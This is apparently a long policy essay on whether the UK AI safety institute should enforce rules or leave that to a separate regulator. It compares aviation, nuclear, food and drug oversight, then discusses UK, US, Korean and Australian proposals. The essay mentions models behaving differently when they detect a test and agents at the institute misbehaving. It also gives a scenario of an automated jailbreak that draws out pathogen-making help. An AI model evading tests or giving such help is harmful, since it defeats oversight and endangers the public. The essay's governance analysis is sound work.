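Suppose the Office's testers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and commissioners leave it on the market because they fear American tariffs. Pressure has then changed an enforcement decision, but the finding is still correct, and other governments, customers and a later Commission can act on it. It would be worse if pressure led the testers to describe the result as inconclusive, because everyone who relies on their work would underestimate the danger, and the distortion would be much harder to detect.

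The pressure described above targeted the EU's rules and how strictly the Commission enforces them, but it could also affect the science indirectly. The Code influences which risks companies test for, so a company that gets a requirement removed may never have to produce an awkward result. The delay in testing Mythos also kept the Office from learning about the model for months. Neither case, however, involved changing a result that testers had already obtained.

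None of these episodes is evidence that pressure has changed a scientific finding at the Office, but they aren't strong evidence that its findings are safe from pressure either, because the Commission has not announced a formal evaluation of any model and outsiders have had little opportunity to check the Office's scientific work. If the Office begins to publish evaluations, researchers could compare them with the UK institute's results for the same models. Different test methods could explain an isolated disagreement. But if the Office were repeatedly more reassuring than the UK institute about models from companies that the Commission was negotiating with, it would need to explain why.

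## What have other industries learned about joining or separating experts and regulators?

Governments have already had to decide whether the experts on aircraft, reactors, food and medicines should also make binding decisions, and they have made different choices. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, studied nine industries for lessons about AI, from certifying airliners to auditing company accounts. Eight of their cases are American, and the ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. For each, they asked who designs the checks, who collects the evidence, who judges it, and who supervises the checkers.

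They also scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven features. Some of the measures are crude, such as Google News results for public concern and salaries for how scarce the necessary skills are.

Public bodies did more of the checking where mistakes could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to verify, and the evidence was sensitive. They also did more in markets with only a few companies, where officials had fewer products to check. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, is heavily involved at every stage of certifying an aircraft. For radio devices, by contrast, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government mainly checks the auditors.

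| Industry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

AI's scores range from below those of power grids to above those of nuclear plants, so they can't show how closely governments should be involved. Stein and colleagues base their recommendations on a judgement that AI's risks could be severe. They think that if policymakers agree, safety institutes should themselves run the tests that concern national security or need deep access to a model. Private auditors could handle standard benchmarks, company governance and most security checks, and the institutes would review their work.

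Even that division would need a lot of people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU. In a separate rough estimate, they say a thorough attack test of one model would take 10 to 100 experts a month. At the upper end, testing a single model would take the UK institute's entire staff for that month.

The study by Stein and colleagues compares public evaluators with private ones. It leaves out enforcement and doesn't measure how well any of the nine systems works, so it doesn't show whether the body that tests models should also punish their developers. But it does reproduce useful staffing figures from Van Loo (2019), who compared how many monitors and lawyers American agencies employ. Monitors made up more than 90% of the combined total at the FAA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory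 Commission, but only 3% at the Federal Trade Commission. Not every monitor is a scientist, but an agency with enforcement powers can evidently employ far more monitors than lawyers.

### US aviation: the right to a reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, decides whether to make them. The board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it independent of the department in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. This matters because an investigator may find that the regulator helped cause a crash.

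Congress separated the investigation of failures from the job of preventing them, which is not a simple split between experts and regulators. The FAA has far more technical staff than the board and uses them to certify aircraft. The board isn't purely advisory, since it hears appeals from pilots and mechanics whom the FAA has penalised.

The board cannot give the FAA orders, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for any action and reasons for any refusal. The board then publishes the recommendation and the reply.

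Since 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has issued more than 15,600 recommendations and closed 82% of them as "acceptable", a judgment the board makes itself. The figure covers all recipients, including airlines, manufacturers and state governments, so it doesn't show how many recommendations the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopts. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports a rate between 80% and 83% for every year from 1988 to 2008.

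The FAA's recent record is worse. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists nine recommendations to the FAA that the board closed that year as acceptable and six that it closed as unacceptable. Another 60 remained open after replies the board considered inadequate. Fifteen closures in one year are too few to establish a rate, but the board also sent the FAA 25 recommendations after a 2009 crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people. The board's chair, Homendy (2026), told Congress that ten of those had ended in unacceptable action by the FAA.

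Since 2008 the NTSB has wanted the FAA to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. It repeated the recommendation in 2021, after a collision in Alaska. According to The Air Current, the FAA preferred voluntary adoption, and when the NTSB objected, the FAA took almost a year and a half to reply that it would add no requirements. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the FAA's failure to implement the board's earlier recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In.

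The board made 50 recommendations after that collision. The FAA's replies appeared on the last day of the 90-day window, and in many of them the agency promised only to review or evaluate the recommendation. Late in 2026 Senator Ted Cruz announced that the House and Senate had agreed in principle to require the equipment in crowded airspace, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. It had taken 18 years, and Congress had to step in. But the board can get quick results when the danger is obvious. It issued urgent recommendations about the airspace in March 2025, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately.

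Parliament could easily copy the duty to reply by requiring developers to answer each serious finding by the UK institute in writing, with reasons for leaving any problem unfixed. The institute would gain no power to punish anyone. Dangerous details would have to stay secret, but the public could eventually learn how often companies reject the institute's advice, which nobody outside knows now.

The deadline would need to be much shorter. Anthropic went from its first Mythos model to Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1 in under five months, so a reply after 90 days might concern a model it had already replaced. The board's recommendations also go mainly to organisations that a regulator supervises, or to the regulator itself. Britain has no frontier-model regulator that could turn a good recommendation into a rule.

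The biggest difference between the National Transportation Safety Board and an AI institute is the evidence they have. The board has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents, and it usually has wreckage, recordings and a known death toll. An AI institute mostly warns about harm that hasn't happened yet. The FAA put off one of the board's recommendations for 18 years despite such evidence, so a developer could easily put off a recommendation based on a laboratory test.

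### French nuclear safety: putting the experts inside the regulator

France separated its nuclear experts from its regulator for most of this century, then joined them. IRSN, an institute founded in 2001, did research and assessed risks, while the nuclear safety authority, ASN, made the decisions. On 1 January 2025, a new authority, ASNR, took over the work of ASN and almost all of IRSN (ASNR, 2026). The merger brought together 1,600 employees of IRSN and 500 officials of ASN, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale.

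France merged IRSN, its nuclear safety institute, with ASN, its nuclear regulator, to help revive the nuclear industry, not in response to an accident. The law's full title calls that revival a "challenge", and the government argued that a single body could examine projects and reach decisions more smoothly as the workload grew. The merger was also defended on grounds of independence. IRSN answered to ministers, whereas ASN was an independent authority, so joining ASN gave the institute's experts more legal protection from the government. The UK's AI institute is part of a ministry, so its staff could gain the same protection by joining an independent regulator.

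The trade union CGT opposed the merger, arguing in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. A union has its members' jobs to think about, but the objection is serious. When two separate bodies disagree in public, outsiders can see that the regulator has departed from expert advice, whereas a manager in a merged body can settle the disagreement before anyone else hears of it.

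Critics also disliked the choice of president. Gazette nucléaire's *Des acteurs du programme nucléaire pour évaluer le soutien aux ENR électriques* points out that he previously ran the agency developing France's deep disposal site for nuclear waste. France could have made the same appointment without a merger. But the merger removed the separate public institute that could have contradicted the regulator if its judgement seemed too favourable.

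There is little evidence yet about who was right. In March 2026 ASNR described itself as fully operational, though it was still merging its information systems, had not yet set up its scientific council, and owed Parliament a second report on the merger. This is ASNR's own account of its progress, and it doesn't show whether its experts now find it harder to disagree with a decision. Nuclear projects take many years, so any effect on safety would be slow to appear.

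The French case is a warning about reorganising, because ASNR was still joining its parts together more than a year after the merger. An AI institute whose testers were busy reorganising for that long would miss several generations of models. However, the argument that merging speeds up decisions is stronger for AI than for nuclear power, because a regulator considering whether to halt an AI launch may have only days, while a reactor operator can wait for one body to advise and another to decide.

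### EU food safety: scientists assess, politicians decide

The EU separated food safety experts from decision-makers after the mad cow crisis. Szawlowska explains in *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* that governments had handled the disease badly in the 1990s and the EU needed to restore consumers' confidence. In 2002 it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks, while the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states decide what to do about them. This was meant to make clear where science ended and politics began, according to Food Safety News' *Risk assessment vs risk management* (2014).

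To assess a food additive, toxicologists look for the highest daily dose that causes no observable harm to animals, and usually divide it by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people. If the animal dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable daily intake for a person is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The scientists can stop there. Politicians then decide which foods may contain the additive, and they can refuse to allow it for other reasons.

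This division depends on an agreed way of turning evidence into a safe limit, which doesn't exist for AI. The UK institute can report that attackers broke a model's safeguards in a certain share of attempts, but no accepted formula converts that share into a safe level of use. Until one exists, an institute that offers an assessment will often have to make part of the decision itself or send politicians a result they can't interpret.

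EFSA also has no laboratories and does no new research, according to its *Risk Assessment vs Risk Management*. It analyses other people's studies. An AI institute that worked this way would depend almost entirely on developers' own tests, because there is almost no independent research on unreleased models. So EFSA's separation of roles may be worth copying, but its reliance on other people's studies is not.

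A separate scientific body does not end arguments about the science either. In 1999 France kept its ban on British beef because its own food agency doubted the advice of the EU's scientists, and the European Court of Justice later ruled against France. If the British and American AI safety institutes disagreed about a model, no court could choose between them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) requires EFSA, the Commission and the member states to cooperate so that assessment and decisions fit together. The Commission relies on an outside agency for its food science, but its own AI Office evaluates AI models. The scientific panel provides some outside advice on AI, although it has no agency supporting it. A commissioner who ignores EFSA has to do so publicly, but might be able to change an unwelcome AI Office finding before publication.

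### US medicines: reviewers who can say no

The FDA both reviews the scientific evidence on new drugs and decides whether to approve them. A company tests its drug in the laboratory and on animals, then in human trials, and sends the results to the FDA. The agency's doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists examine the data, often repeating the company's analysis, and its inspectors visit trial sites and factories. Senior officials then approve or reject the drug. The burden of proof is on the company, which cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

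The FDA's most famous success came from a reviewer's power to delay a drug. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at that time, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who had only recently joined, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. If Kelsey had only been able to advise, the drug might already have been on sale in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

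The FDA's experience is also evidence against the strongest form of the argument from candour. Companies regularly ask to meet the agency while they are still designing their trials, even though it can later reject the drug, because its advice improves their chances of approval. An AI institute that could fine developers but not control entry to the market would lack this incentive to offer, so companies might talk to it less freely than they do to the FDA.

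An agency that combines experts and regulators can still overrule its experts. In 2020, none of eleven outside advisers to the FDA voted to accept the more favourable of two main trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as primary evidence that it worked. One of the agency's own statisticians was also unconvinced. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on the grounds that it reduced a protein associated with the disease, and three advisers resigned. The public could follow the dispute because the advisers met in public and the FDA published its reviewers' documents. A merged AI body could do the same, withholding dangerous details, which would make it harder to hide its testers' objections.

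Drug companies have paid for part of this work since 1992, through fees that come with target dates for decisions. A standard review takes about ten months. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for AI evaluation partly through industry fees too, but the funding is easier to copy than the review itself. A pill has a fixed composition and a stated purpose, and doctors can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, its developer may change it within a week, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. A ten-month review would also be long relative to a frontier model's lifespan.

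In medicines, the FDA shows that good scientists will work for a regulator and that companies will talk to one. I would draw a narrower lesson from this than the common claim that "AI needs an FDA", because the FDA's experience doesn't show that anyone could yet write an approval standard for a frontier model.

### The Atomic Energy Commission: a different separation

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage a private nuclear power industry and also regulate its safety. Critics thought the first job was corrupting the second. In hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the Commission's own laboratories expressed doubts about emergency cooling systems that the Commission had defended. People who want to keep AI safety institutes out of regulation sometimes cite the Commission's break-up, but its critics objected to combining regulation with promotion, not with technical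 expertise.

In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. Energy research and development went to a new body, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new regulator kept engineers and scientists to review reactors, and the Act gave it its own research office.

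The two questions are easy to confuse, so it helps to set them side by side:

| Body | Promotes the industry? | Has its own experts? | Makes binding decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No | Yes | Yes |
| IRSN, before the merger | No | Yes | No |
| EFSA | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
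| US institute | Yes | Yes | No |

On these three questions, the EU AI Office looks partly like the old US Atomic Energy Commission, because it both supports and regulates European AI. But the American agency built reactors and designed weapons, while the Office doesn't build frontier models and its reputation depends much less on them.

The 1974 precedent is also relevant to the US institute, even though it regulates nobody. Its staff are supposed to help American AI spread at home and abroad, and a tester with that goal has a reason to play down a flaw in an American model. If Congress ever gave the institute enforcement powers, the precedent would be a good reason to move its promotional work elsewhere first, but not to take the testers away from the regulator.

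## Could a separate regulator use the institute's expertise?

Britain could keep the UK institute out of enforcement and give another body the power to act on its findings. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed this in November 2026. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. American and Australian politicians have proposed other ways to divide the work, and South Korea already has a version in law.

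### The Commons committee's plan

The MPs worked quickly. They held their first hearing on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees said they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned the UK institute and senior officials. They agreed their report four weeks later.

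The developers assured the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But the Society for Computers & Law (SCL) reports that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. One developer could therefore release a model that another would hold back, and both could claim to have kept their word.

The committee's main argument for a regulator is that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Better access would not solve the last problem, because a developer that disagrees with testers about what the results mean can still decline to act.

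The MPs did not ask for these powers to go to the institute, because they attribute its success to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent, and they want to protect both. They also think decisions about acceptable risk belong to ministers, who answer to Parliament. Technical experts could not settle those decisions anyway. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

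Under the plan, the regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims. It could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use if nobody could control its risks. A major change to a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, which would make it harder for a developer to have one version tested and sell another. Developers would also have to report near misses as well as incidents.

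The power to pause testing could help with the problem, described earlier, that an institute with enforcement powers might have to investigate its own accidents. If Parliament applied the rules to public bodies too, the regulator could investigate the UK institute when its agents misbehave, as they did in July 2026.

The power to pause training would have less effect, since the committee acknowledges that most leading developers are outside Britain's legal reach.

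### How ministers have responded

Ministers have two months to answer the human rights committee's September report, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). On the same timetable, they should reply to *Guardrails for growth* by about 18 January 2027.

The government has committed itself to little so far. On 23 September, before the hearings began, AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. Narayan (2026) said the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This wording allows for a new regulator but doesn't promise one.

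Andy Burnham went further on 30 November, twelve days after the report came out. According to IBTimes UK, his principles for the Manchester Compact include independent checks on developers and a requirement to report incidents, both of which the committee had asked for. But the Compact would be an international agreement, which Burnham hopes to reach in November 2027, and the committee had warned that work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

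In a rival proposal, the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a single statutory body to oversee AI companies, write codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its remit would cover the whole supply chain, from the company that develops a model to the organisation that uses it. People would have one place to take a complaint. However, it would have to deal with both biased profiling and biological weapons, and specialists in frontier models might be a small part of its staff.

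### Where the regulator would sit

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed something close to the Commons committee's plan more than a year earlier. The UK institute would stay inside government as a separate source of expertise, modelled on the National Cyber Security Centre, and would inform an independent regulator that dealt only with frontier AI companies. The paper doesn't assign the regulator's job to Ofcom, the communications regulator, or to any other existing body.

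They repeat the Tony Blair Institute's concern that regulating companies could make it harder for the institute to work with them. They add that this concern might be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. Making the regulator a separate body may not help much with that. In September 2026 the White House got developers to withhold models from the institute, even though it had no regulatory powers. If a separate British regulator later fined OpenAI, an angry administration could cut off the institute's access again, even though the institute hadn't imposed the fine.

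The proposed regulator would enforce broad duties and let companies choose how to meet them. Developers would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft and give relevant information to regulators and users.

They suggest several ways to decide which models the rules cover. One is to cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Another is to cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the second rule would cover models above 5 × 10^25. This threshold would rise automatically as training runs grew, but a competitor's huge new model could raise it enough to exempt a model that a company was already planning.

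Ritchie and colleagues also worry that the British market is small enough that some companies may leave if Britain demands more than they already do. They therefore recommend staying close to the EU's rules and the promises companies made at the Seoul summit. A regulator that did this would cost developers less but add less protection beyond what the EU already provides.

### South Korea and Australia

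South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a supporting role. The science ministry may run an institute to analyse risks, research evaluation methods and support the safety duties that apply to the largest models. Developers submit their safety results to the ministry, which can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

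This separation is weaker than the British committee wants, because one ministry oversees the research, enforces the Act and promotes the Korean AI industry. The maximum fine is also trivial for a large developer. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the Act's record to the end of 2026 provides little evidence of how well the arrangement works.

Australia's plan is less advanced but closer to the British one. On 10 November 2026 its government proposed a new AI safety regulator that would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee has since made recommendations that include more money for the country's existing AI safety institute and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies.

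The Australian committee also suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of institutes. A small country could then rely on a test by the UK institute, for example, instead of repeating it. But the UK institute still needs the developer's consent to run that test, so a foreign law that relied on it would also depend on that consent.

### The draft Great American AI Act

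A proposed US bill, the Great American AI Act, would have private auditors check developers and the US institute check the auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Transformer reports that the bill would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a large developer would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, then hire an "independent verification organization" to audit it and check whether the company was obeying the law. The institute's director would license and oversee these organisations. Developers would also report critical safety incidents to the director.

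According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the auditors would judge whether a developer's framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a term the Act would define. Congress would thus set the acceptable level of risk, much as ministers would in Britain. A definition in an act of Congress is harder for a new administration to weaken, but harder to update when models change.

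Lori Trahan's office (2026) argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". This is plausible for recruitment, since a private firm can pay specialists more than a government department can. Under its proposal, private auditors would cover the risks of cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Federal and state authorities would enforce the law together, as they do with children's online privacy.

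The proposal is weakest when an auditor and a developer disagree. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If an auditor found a dangerous flaw the week before a launch and recommended a delay, the developer could launch anyway. The arrangement would give outsiders better information about developers, but neither the auditor nor the institute could stop a release.

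The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. The audit provisions are now in the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) covered on 23 July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September, Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

The most contested part of the draft would override state laws on how companies build models, and would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Transformer judged that this provision left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

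### Separating the test standard from the test

The Federation of American Scientists wants one body to set a test standard and another to apply it, because the National Security Agency (NSA) now does both for American cyber tests.

Suppose the NSA writes a test that measures how well a model finds software flaws, but not how well it combines several flaws into one attack. A dangerous model could then score below the threshold. The people who wrote the test would have little reason to doubt the result, but an outside assessor who had seen the model carry out an attack might question the test.

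The Federation wants research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to check the NSA's work. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that the extra check would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

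The centres would be independent of developers but less independent of the government. They work under contract to the Defense Department, which is their main customer and includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell the department that one of its own agencies had written a bad test.

The same concern applies to the British plan. If the UK institute both designed a biological test and reported the result to the regulator, a developer could fairly ask who had checked the test. The power to require independent verification would help, provided the verifier could question the institute's method and not just repeat it.

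### Who can demand access

Parliament would have to decide whether the institute or the regulator could require a developer to provide a model for testing. If only the regulator could, the institute would have to ask it for help whenever a developer refused, which might take days. If the institute had the power, it could start testing sooner, but developers might become more guarded with it.

Parliament could avoid much of this problem by putting the duty in law. For example, the law might require every developer above a certain threshold to supply its model, including a version without safeguards, 30 days before release. Neither body would ordinarily need to demand a model, and the regulator would step in only when a company broke the rule.

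### What the institute can pass on

How open developers are with the institute probably depends more on the rules for sharing information with the regulator than on whether the two bodies are separate. A developer would be just as guarded with an institute that passed everything to the regulator as with the regulator itself.

The National Cyber Security Centre, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* uses as its model, has dealt with a similar problem. Companies ask it for help after a cyberattack, and the Information Commissioner's Office can fine them if poor security exposed personal data. In a 2023 memorandum, the centre agreed not to share a company's information about an incident with the Information Commissioner without first seeking the company's consent.

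The Australian committee recommends a "limited-use" rule for information that companies must give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found.

If the engineer from the earlier example told the institute that a safety filter fails in one language, a rule like this would stop the regulator from using her message to fine her company, but the regulator could still test the filter itself. The company might object that the regulator knew to test that language only because of her message. Parliament could also exclude evidence obtained through such a tip, but then a company could escape penalties for almost anything by confessing to it early.

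A narrower rule seems better. The regulator couldn't use the engineer's message in a penalty case, but it could use evidence from its own tests. It could also use the message to delay a release, since knowing about a dangerous flaw is of little use if the regulator can't act on it.

### Whether the regulator must reply

A regulator could quietly ignore the institute unless Parliament required a reply, as American aviation law does. If the institute reported a serious flaw before a launch, the regulator might have two days to say what it would do and three months to publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details.

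Publishing the reply would also help outsiders see where a decision had gone wrong. If a dangerous model reached the market, they could tell whether the institute had missed the flaw, the regulator had dismissed it, or ministers had set the limit too high. According to SCL, the committee thinks companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and who acts when a company exceeds them.

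### Who pays

Under the American draft, each large developer would hire its own auditor. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) counts only five major American frontier developers, so auditors would have few customers. An auditor that worked for all five and earned the same from each would lose a fifth of its income if one left, which would give it a strong reason to be lenient. The institute could counter this by threatening to withdraw an auditor's licence, but only if it had enough staff to notice poor audits.

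A levy would make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could choose the auditor for each model. The companies would still bear the cost, but they could no longer pick a lenient auditor. Taxpayers could fund the institute separately, so that its research budget would not shrink when a developer complained or the industry's revenue fell.

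### The case against a separate regulator

A separate regulator would need some of the same scarce specialists as the institute. Ritchie and colleagues say the regulator needs "significant expertise", so even supporters of the split accept some duplication. If the regulator hired 15 frontier-model specialists from the UK institute, the institute would lose about 15% of its staff. Secondments would reduce the need for permanent hires, but a tester who spent a year helping prepare a case against a developer might then find it harder to work informally with that company.

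Handing evidence from one body to another also takes time, which was one reason France merged its nuclear experts with its regulator. The British plan would be particularly slow if the regulator had to ask ministers about acceptable risk in each case. Ministers could avoid this by publishing the limits in advance, but would have to revise them as models changed.

A more basic objection is that the regulator may not understand the evidence it receives. If the regulator always accepted the institute's conclusions, the institute would in effect decide which models to stop, and developers would soon treat its testers as enforcers. If the regulator relied on whichever side argued more confidently, a company with hundreds of researchers would have a large advantage.

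To avoid this, the regulator needs enough specialists to read the test records, repeat a sample of the attempts and recognise when a developer's reply doesn't address the finding. It doesn't need to reproduce all the institute's work. Without such specialists, it would be better to give the institute the powers openly, because everyone would then know who was making the decision.

### A disputed biological test

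Suppose an American developer is five days from launching a model in Britain, the EU and the United States. Testers at the UK institute use an automated attack on the model's biological safeguards. In 12 of 40 attempts, the model gives detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen. The developer adds a filter, repeats the attack 20 times and gets no harmful answers. It says the problem is fixed and the launch will go ahead.

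Twenty failed attempts in a row do not firmly rule out that the attack still works up to about 14% of the time. At a 14% success rate, the developer would have about a 5% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), and an attacker who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence. A computer could run them within five days. But testers would also need to adapt the attack to the new filter, and biologists would have to check whether any answers would help someone make the pathogen. That work could easily take longer.

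| Arrangement | Who can demand more testing? | Who can delay the release? | What can the developer contest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK now | Nobody | In practice, only the developer | The finding, but there is no legal order to appeal |
| US now | Nobody, under the voluntary agreements | The developer, or the government through export controls | An export restriction, mainly by negotiation |
| EU now | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Commission, if the case meets strict conditions | The evidence and the legal basis, before the Court of Justice |
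| Commons committee's plan | The new regulator | The new regulator | The regulator's order, through whatever appeal Parliament creates |

Under the current British arrangement, nobody can stop the developer from launching. The institute can ask for the filtered version and more time, but the developer can refuse both. Ministers can call the company's chief executive. The institute can also warn the security services, or announce that the safeguards failed, without explaining how, but it might lose access to the company's next model if it makes an announcement.

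In the United States, government testers can ask for more time under their agreement with the developer. The White House's separate review concerns cyber abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a biological flaw would probably not trigger it.

The Commerce Department could still intervene with export controls. When it did so in June 2026, Anthropic also withdrew its models from American users to avoid breaking the rules, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A restriction on foreigners could therefore stop this launch in the United States as well. American law largely exempts export-control decisions from the usual court review, so the developer would mostly have to negotiate.

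In the EU, the Commission can demand information and access to the model, but five days is too short for its usual sequence of questions, testing and formal measures. Realistically, it would have to issue an interim order keeping the model off the market. The 12 successful attacks might be enough to justify one, if the UK institute's agreement with the developer allowed the institute to share them. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it unless the judges suspended it.

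Under the committee's plan, the institute would send its results to the new regulator, which could delay the British launch and order independent verification. This would work best if ministers had already set a limit for biological risk. Otherwise the regulator would have to ask them to set one only days before the launch, while the developer argued that ministers were inventing the rule to block its product.

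Parliament would need to decide whether the regulator's order stays in force during an appeal. If an appeal automatically suspended the order, the developer could launch on time by filing one. If the order stayed in force indefinitely, a mistaken test could keep a safe model off the market for months. A sensible compromise would be a delay of perhaps two weeks that ended automatically unless the independent testers confirmed the problem.

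The developer could still launch in the United States on the original date. British customers would have to wait, but anyone with access to the American version could try the attack on it, including someone planning to use the pathogen in Britain.
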